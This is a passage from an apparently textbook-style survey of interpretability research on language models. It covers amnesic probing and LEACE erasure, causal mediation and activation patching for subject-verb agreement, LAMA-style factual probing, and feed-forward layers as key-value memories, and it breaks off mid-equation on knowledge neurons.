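Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to locate a property in BERT-base, deleted it, and measured how well the model still predicted words. The deletion method comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It starts with a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the direction $w$, the method subtracts every hidden state's component along $w$, as Acevedo and colleagues later did to remove syntax from DeepSeek-V3's vectors. With $w=(1,0)$, the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and this probe can no longer tell any two words apart.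 A new probe trained on the projected vectors often still works, because several directions carry overlapping information. The procedure therefore repeats until no linear probe does clearly better than always guessing the most common label. The complete edit is a product of projections,

$$P=P_{N(W_m)}\cdots P_{N(W_1)}\,P_{N(W_0)}$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of probe $i$, and $P_{N(W_i)}$ projects onto the vectors for which that probe's output is zero. For a property with 45 labels, each round can remove up to 45 directions.

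Any large edit could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equally many random directions. In a second control, they gave the deleted labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer, to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage. The table gives results for the final hidden states, from which the unmodified model predicts 94% of words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
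|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to rule out a relation. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply a large loss. A probe found phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT's output layer predicted words just as well without them. Earlier layers may still use them, and Elazar and colleagues found some effect in the middle layers.

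The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks, because removing them meant removing 738 of 768 dimensions, leaving only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. The starting accuracy of 94% is also unusual, because BERT could see the words and mostly had to reproduce them. When the words were masked, accuracy started at 57%, and removing dependency labels did exactly as much damage as removing random directions.

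Removing coarse part-of-speech information gave a clearer result on masked words. BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Knowing that a word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

### Exact linear erasure

Later methods delete less of the representation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, based on the difference between the average vectors of two classes, hid gender from linear probes about as well as many rounds of the older method. *LEACE* (2023) proved why equal averages are enough. A linear probe's average score over all nouns equals its score for the average noun vector. If every class has the same average vector, a probe's average score is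 the same for every class, and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat a constant guess, the class averages must be equal.

Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the part correlated with the labels $Z$, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes exactly that part. For 18 parts of speech in BERT-base, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360.

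Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the original experiment with both methods. The table gives the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly, again from a starting point of 94%:

| What was removed | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
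| Property, repeated projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those drops are not evidence about syntax. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, which supports the conclusion that BERT uses this information. But the loss from removing dependency labels is about 7 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

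LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and later layers of a network are not linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds for a dataset as a whole but not within each class of a task. For example, erasing gender from a set of biographies makes the average vectors for men and women equal overall, but the averages for male and female nurses may still differ.

Because LEACE changes so little, it can run at every layer of a large model. *LEACE* reports results for removing part-of-speech information this way from seven causal models. LLaMA-30B's prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 scored on the same text by a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still beat that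 baseline, so some of the damage in Pythia must have another cause.

### Changing a property instead of deleting it

Deleting a property can show that it matters to a model, but the model might use it for something unrelated to grammar. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) made a more specific prediction in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the masked verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love" and should agree with "skater". If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb, making the masked position appear to be inside the clause should make BERT more likely to predict "are".

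They trained a series of probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave eight perpendicular directions. They then split the hidden state into a part $h^N$ without this information and a component along each direction. With each $w$ scaled to length 1, the two edited versions are

$$h^{\pm}=h^{N}\pm\alpha\sum_{w}|w\cdot h|\,w$$

All eight probes classify $h^+$ as inside a clause and $h^-$ as outside one, whatever the original position. The constant $\alpha$, set to 4, exaggerates the difference between the two. The training sentences had only past-tense verbs, which don't change with the subject's number, so the directions were unlikely to encode grammatical number.

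In BERT-base, using $h^+$ to edit layer 7 raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points from a baseline of about 8%. Moving the position further outside the clause lowered this probability by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, it lowered the probability by up to 16 points. As the hypothesis predicts, the edit had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Random directions produced no such pattern.

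Probes accurately detected clause boundaries at every layer, but only edits to layers 5 to 8 changed BERT's choice of verb as expected. Edits using directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, but had smaller effects. BERT therefore has a partly general representation of relative clauses and uses it for agreement, a stronger conclusion than any of the probing results support.

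### Causal mediation

The methods so far look for a property's direction in a whole layer. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) asked which individual neurons and heads carry an effect from the input to the output. They took their framework from medicine, where a drug may cure a disease directly but may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. In a language model, changing a word in the input is like changing the drug, and a neuron plays the role of the aspirin.

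One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio $y$ of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change:

$$\text{TE}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1=\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6$$

To split this effect, Vig and colleagues ran the model on both prompts and exchanged the value $z$ of one component:

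$$\text{NDE}=\frac{y_{\text{man}}(z_{\text{nurse}})}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1,\qquad \text{NIE}=\frac{y_{\text{nurse}}(z_{\text{man}})}{y_{\text{nurse}}}-1$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) measures how the ratio changes when the input word changes from "nurse" to "man" but the component keeps its value from "nurse". The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures how the ratio changes when the input word stays "nurse" but the component takes its value from "man". If that substitution raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the NIE would be 1.

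In GPT-2 small, exchanging 4% of the neurons had the same effect as exchanging all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation depends on whom "she" refers to. Exchanging the attention weights of 10 heads had the same effect as exchanging those of all 144.

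Many of the remaining components reduced the effect, so a small group can match the total while the effects of the others cancel out. Neurons depended heavily on one another: their separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all of them changed together. The separate effects of heads roughly added up to their combined effect. For BERT-large, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored multi-word continuations.

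### Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) applied the method to grammar. The researchers switched the subject between singular and plural and measured how much the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms changed. If a model prefers the right form 50 to 1 in both cases, the total effect is 50 × 50 − 1 = 2,499. When the verb directly followed its subject, the total effect in GPT-2 models was between 1,000 and 5,000, and it was not higher in larger models.

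A phrase that put another noun between the subject and verb, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", lowered the total effect. Adverbs raised it, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. GPT-2 also performed better on plural subjects than singular ones in every construction.

The indirect effects of neurons grew towards the top of the network when the subject and verb were adjacent. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked in the upper middle layers and fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, and they found the same contrast in Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model. XLNet, which learns from many different word orders, showed a single pattern.

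Two patterns across layers are only indirect evidence of two mechanisms, since they don't show what the neurons compute. Some further detail comes from one layer of GPT-2 medium, where pairs of constructions that were more similar grammatically shared more of their most important neurons.

Interventions on attention heads gave no consistent results. Finlayson and colleagues may have exchanged attention weights, as Vig and colleagues had. If so, the exchange would probably change little, because a head that attends to the subject does so whether the subject is singular or plural, and the grammatical number is in the vector the head copies.

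### Testing a whole algorithm

An indirect effect shows that a component matters but not what it represents. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start from a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The hypothesis holds exactly if, for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$,

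$$C^{\,S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{\,L\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where $C$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, and $S$ the algorithm's intermediate sum. The output has to match a new answer that belongs to neither input, which a merely damaged network would be unlikely to produce.

Their main test used logic puzzles, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A fine-tuned BERT-base solved 88.5% of the test items, and an LSTM solved 46.3%. The algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results up a tree. Interchange interventions found a partial, approximate match to this structure in BERT and no sign of it in the LSTM, so the algorithm doesn't fully explain BERT's answers. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), trains networks to pass these intervention tests instead of searching for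 structure after training.

### Activation patching

Vig and colleagues' indirect effect and Geiger and colleagues' interchange are both forms of what researchers now call activation patching. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Vig and colleagues and to Kevin Meng and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to trace facts in GPT models. The researcher runs a model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the answer, then copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. A common score is

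$$\text{effect}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. If $D$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.8.

Patching a component affects everything computed after it, whereas path patching isolates the connection between two components. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the indirect-object circuit by hand. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program that tests connections one by one, starting from the output, and discards those that make little difference. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) combines component patching and path patching to find the heads in Qwen3 and GPT-2 that link plural pronouns to what they refer to.

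Testing every component is slow, because each needs its own run. Attribution patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a way to find candidates for exact patching, estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\Delta D\approx(z_{\text{clean}}-z_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial z}$$

This is the same kind of approximation as Michel and colleagues' importance score for BERT's heads, and it can fail when the change in $z$ is large.

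Researchers have also intervened on units smaller than a layer's full vector. In 2024, Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts published CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for finding a single direction that controls a grammatical choice. They tested the methods on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The most effective was distributed alignment search, which grew out of Geiger and colleagues' work. It trains the direction to make interchange interventions succeed, whereas a probe is trained only to predict a label.

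### Agreement in larger models

In 2024, Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B in English and Spanish. In both languages, one attention head writes the subject's number to the position before the verb, and a few neurons in the last feed-forward layers read it. The model represents the number as a direction in the hidden state. Graichen and colleagues report that steering the activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English sentences flipped the number of the Spanish verb. So the two languages must share at least part of the mechanism.

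The agreement circuit in Pythia 1B has the same outline. Work on larger models fits the idea that information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched models including OLMo-2-13B on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Patching changed the answer only at the subject in early layers and only at the final token in late layers. However, this task requires the model to recall a noun, not choose a verb form.

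*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tests subject-verb agreement in models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, by mirroring the hidden state along one axis. During free generation, the edit is applied only where "is", "are", "was" or "were" is likely to come next, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the text. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the comparison between languages by patching every attention head and correlating the maps of which heads matter.

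### States the model never visits

All these methods can put a model into a state that no real sentence would produce. Setting a value to zero is the riskiest choice. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing the massive activations did great damage, but setting them to their average did none. A patch uses a value from a real run, but its combination with the surrounding values may still be new. If a researcher patches in a plural subject halfway through the network, other tokens may already carry information from the original singular subject. Ravfogel and colleagues' edit also multiplied components of the hidden state by four, though other multipliers gave similar trends.

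Random controls help detect general damage, as does predicting exactly which answer should change. The choice of measure also matters, because a patch that makes both "is" and "are" very unlikely can still change the ratio between them. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a score that penalises changes unrelated to number. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda showing that patching results can vary substantially with the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt.

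An edit may have exactly the predicted effect but work through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies this by planting artificial pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. One kind of pathway gives extra input to an existing neuron that strongly affects the choice of verb. The researcher edits the subject's number in prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", then repeats the edit with the pathway switched off. If the verb changes only while the pathway is on, the edit worked through a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which pathways to switch off, so a successful edit can't rule out the wrong mechanism.

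An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Other components may compensate for the edit (self-repair), or the model may encode the property nonlinearly in a way the edit missed. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore treat their positive results as evidence that the model uses the property, but advise more caution about the layers where nothing changed.

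## Testing factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions

Predicting a hidden word sometimes takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To complete "Dante was born in …", a model needs to know Dante's birthplace, which BERT could have learned from Wikipedia, part of its training text. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used such sentences to measure how many facts BERT had learned. They suggested that language models might become an alternative to databases of facts extracted from text.

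### The LAMA test

Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), starts from facts with a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an object $o$, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each database relation they wrote one template $t_r$, here "X was born in Y". They put the subject in place of X, masked Y, and had the model rank a vocabulary $V$ of about 21,000 words:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o\in V}P\left(o\mid t_r(s)\right)$$

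The model counts as knowing the fact if its top word $\hat{o}$ is correct. The test involves no fine-tuning, and every answer must be a single token.

The facts came from four sources: Google-RE (births and deaths, from Wikipedia), T-REx (41 relations from the database Wikidata), ConceptNet (common sense, such as "Ravens can fly") and SQuAD (reading questions rewritten as statements). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The baseline always gives the most common answer for the relation in the test data.

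| | Facts | BERT-large | Most common answer | Relation extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| T-REx, one-to-one (capitals) | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-one (place of birth) | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many (shared borders) | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | 4.8 | – |
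| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | – | – |

The relation-extraction system turns sentences into database entries. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to express the tested facts and used an oracle to correct its matching of names. BERT-large nearly matched the system's T-REx score with the oracle, but without the oracle the system scored only 6.1%. On SQuAD, a question-answering system that searches Wikipedia scored 37.5%, about twice BERT-large's score.

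The T-REx result is less impressive when compared with the baseline. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, and its high one-to-one score comes from only two relations, country to capital and capital to country. BERT also did better when the object was common in its training text, but not when the subject was, as one would expect of a model that often guesses a common answer.

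Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what the model knew, since a different template might elicit a fact that theirs had missed. That claim assumes that a right answer shows knowledge, which later studies disputed.

### Guesses from names

BERT-base correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it gives Italian. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) measured how much guessing from names contributes to the LAMA score. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of the questions, and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three.

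On Google-RE and T-REx together, the filter lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 20.2% and BERT-large's from 30.6% to 23.0%. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for the person or thing itself, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, BERT-base's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which makes it unlikely that the remaining questions are simply harder. The filter can still remove questions that BERT could answer from real knowledge, because BERT may know that Jean Marais spoke French and also recognise the name as French.

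### The same answer with and without "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's templates. BERT-large completes both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly". On T-REx, its top prediction stayed the same after negation for 45% of many-to-one facts and 54% of many-to-many facts. Some of the changes were sensible, such as when BERT completed "The capital of X is not …" with words like "listed" and "known", which are more likely there than a city's name.

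Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) gave BERT a choice between a true and a false completion. BERT-base and BERT-large preferred the true one in every affirmative sentence like "A robin is a …" and in none of the negated ones. Both models did much better on negated sentences that people might write, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very …". BERT-large preferred the true completion in all of these, though the set had only 16 sentences in total. Ettinger attributes the improvement to how often such statements occur in the training text.

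A single distracting word could also change the answer. Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front, as in "Talk? Birds can …", which BERT completed with "talk". On many-to-one T-REx facts, accuracy fell from 100% to 40% when the distractor was one of BERT's own highly ranked wrong answers, and to 78% when it was chosen at random. Accuracy recovered only partly when twenty neutral sentences separated the distractor from the question.

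BERT may still have learned that birds fly, but these failures show that a high probability for "fly" reflects an association between the words, which may be the same whether the sentence affirms or denies the fact.

### Sensitivity to wording

Because LAMA uses only one template per relation, it also misses facts that a model could produce with different wording. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected alternative templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both subject and object, and by translating templates into German and back. Changing "plays in Y position" to "plays at Y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. Using the best single template for each relation raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 43.9%. Accuracy was 56.1% when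 a fact counted as known if the model produced it with any of about 40 templates, although 40 attempts also give a model more chances to guess.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a model gives the same answer to every wording. They wrote and checked 328 templates for 38 relations. For a fact with $n$ templates, where $\hat{o}_k$ is the answer to template $k$, consistency is the share of pairs that agree:

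$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbb{1}[\hat{o}_k=\hat{o}_l]$$

The model could choose only among objects that occur with the relation, which made the task easier than LAMA. BERT-large was still only 61.1% consistent. It answered 48.1% of questions correctly with LAMA's wording, 65.7% with at least one wording and 29.5% with all of them. The share of facts it appears to know therefore more than doubles between the strictest criterion and the loosest. Consistency alone is little evidence of knowledge, since a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%.

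### Prompts that learn the answers

Because wording matters so much, researchers have tried training it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the template's words with vectors that need not correspond to any word. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained these vectors to make the right objects more probable, using 800 facts per relation, none of them in the test. BERT-base's score on T-REx rose from 31.1% with the original templates to 48.6%.

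The training facts can reveal test answers, so this may not be the tighter lower bound it appears to be. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on those facts, without BERT, and it scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA. With the trained vectors, even a BERT with random weights, which can't contain any learned facts, gave some correct answers. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for grammar probes, these controls show what the training contributed.

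Zhong and colleagues then called a fact "easy" if the word-counting classifier or a retrained BERT that had lost some or all of its pretrained weights could predict it:

| | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Best trained word sequence | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Trained vectors | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Most of the improvement was on easy facts, which make up less than a third of the test. The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is better evidence of knowledge the original templates missed, though some of those facts may also be predictable from patterns the controls didn't detect.

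### Answers that follow the prompt

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that the template influences the answer even without training. They built a second dataset with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new dataset. For each relation, the five most common correct answers covered 7.8% of the new facts, but BERT gave its five most common predictions for 52.2% of them.

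Cao and colleagues also masked the subject, leaving only "… was born in …". In more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution of answers correlated above 0.6 with BERT's answers for actual subjects. A template can therefore score well because the answers it makes most likely happen to be common in the test. On questions about where someone worked, "X was born in Y" scored 40.3%, while the accurate "X used to work in Y" scored only 11.0%.

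This is the strongest objection to the original scores, but it doesn't show that BERT had learned no facts. On the balanced dataset, always giving the same answer for each relation would score about 1.7%, a tenth of BERT-large's score. The balanced dataset probably also contains rarer answers, so part of the drop may reflect facts that rarely appeared in BERT's training data.

LAMA's score can thus underestimate or overestimate what a model knows. Unsuitable templates make it too low, while names that hint at the answer and answers shared by many questions make it too high. Training the prompt corrects the underestimate but can worsen the overestimate. Filtering or balancing the test corrects the overestimate, but the score still depends on the template.

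### Larger models, negation and wording

Causal models need a different format, because they can't use words after a blank. *BEAR* (2024) turns each candidate answer into a complete statement and checks whether the model gives the true one the highest likelihood. This works for both masked and causal models and allows answers of any length, whereas LAMA allowed only single-token answers.

Larger models recall far more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references and found that recall improves along an S-shaped curve with the number of parameters and with how often the topic occurs in the training data. The additional facts are mainly rarer ones, since smaller models already recall the common ones.

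*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced this insensitivity. However, *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction-tuned models recalled fewer facts than their pretrained versions. The 2026 benchmark also found that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether a sentence expresses the same negation with a prefix or with "not".

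*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found components in open-weight models that process negation correctly even when the answer is wrong, so an inability to represent negation no longer seems to be the cause of the errors. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, some attention heads suppress concepts related to the negated phrase. More importantly, the models build a vector for the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Attention in late layers then favours simple shortcuts, and disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy.

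Sensitivity to wording has shrunk but not disappeared. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell by about 12 to 13% in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, presumably because the new wording made some wrong options more probable as text. The paper also reports small but clear gaps in frontier models.

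### Facts retrievable in one direction

Most LAMA questions ask for the object of a fact. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a causal model that has learned who Tom Cruise's mother is (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. They called this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed question has to follow logically from the fact, so swapping the two names around "is" doesn't always make a fair test.

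A causal model trained on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" learns to predict the mother from the son but not the reverse, a failure known as the reversal curse. BERT's training can mask either name. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared masked training with a version adapted for causal-style models. Both can mitigate the curse, but only if the model is also trained to predict the name that comes first in the sentence. Probes and distances between hidden states suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries. Masked training therefore seems to teach the fact once in each direction, without producing a single representation that works for both.

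### Facts a model holds but does not produce

A model may also fail to give an answer that its hidden states identify as correct. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores higher than a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

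where $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs and $S$ is a way of scoring answers. External scores use the model's probabilities, either for generating the answer or for calling it true when asked. The internal score comes from a linear probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained on hidden states for other questions. Knowledge is hidden if the internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

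One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Matching each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probabilities of generating the answers ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its judgements of whether the answers were true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score exceeded the best external one by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions (7.2% under a stricter definition), the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These correct answers were extremely improbable, so the probe is unlikely to have succeeded just by favouring probable answers. But the study covers only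 four relations, with one wording per question.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever the model had failed to produce it raised accuracy to 32.0%, so repeated sampling missed much of the hidden knowledge.

The main problem in the strongest models is now recalling facts they have already encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26 to 34% directly. These models still have difficulty with rare facts, and their recall still depends on the direction of the question. A wrong answer from them is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing, as Petroni and colleagues had argued for BERT.

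When the models reason before answering, the failures fall to 11 or 12%. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found two reasons reasoning helps even with questions that need no logical steps. The extra tokens allow more computation, whatever their content, and recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. If the recalled facts are false, the answer is less likely to be right.

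## Feed-forward layers as stores of facts

If BERT has learned that Dante was born in Florence, its weights must contain that association somewhere. The feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look because they hold about two thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that these layers work like a memory, in which an input that matches a stored pattern retrieves a stored vector.

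### Keys and values

Leaving out the bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})V=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is a token's hidden state and $f$ a nonlinear function. The vectors $k_i$ in the first matrix are the keys and the vectors $v_i$ in the second are the values. The dot product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches a key, and $f(x\cdot k_i)$ sets how much of the corresponding value the layer adds to the hidden state. The formula resembles attention, but training fixes these keys and values, whereas an attention head computes its own from the text. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues had already pointed out the resemblance in 2017.

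Suppose a layer has two keys. The first, (1, 0), matches phrases about time that end in "a", and its value raises the score of "while" by 1. The second, (0, 1), matches sports news, and its value raises the score of "match" by 2. If $f$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the input (3, 1) adds 3 to "while" and 2 to "match". The input (−1, 2) adds nothing to "while" and 4 to "match".

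Geva and colleagues studied a causal model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They expected similar results for BERT but did not test it. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that matched each key best. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 65 to 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated layers 1 to 9, while topics and other semantic patterns dominated layers 10 to 16. For example, one key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. However, only one person judged each key, and the 25 best matches don't show how a key responds to ordinary text.

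To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied them by the output embeddings, as the logit lens does with hidden states. They then checked whether each value's top word was the actual next word in the example that best matched its key. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. Some values therefore predict the next word, though this test doesn't detect such predictions in most of them. A layer's prediction also usually didn't come from a single value. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value.

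*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim that people can interpret these units. However, the 2020 experiments dealt with phrase endings and topics, and did not test whether the units store facts.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in BERT-base. A neuron here is one of the 3,072 coefficients $f(x\cdot k_i)$ in a feed-forward layer. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]", they scored every neuron at the masked position with integrated gradients:

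$$\text{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

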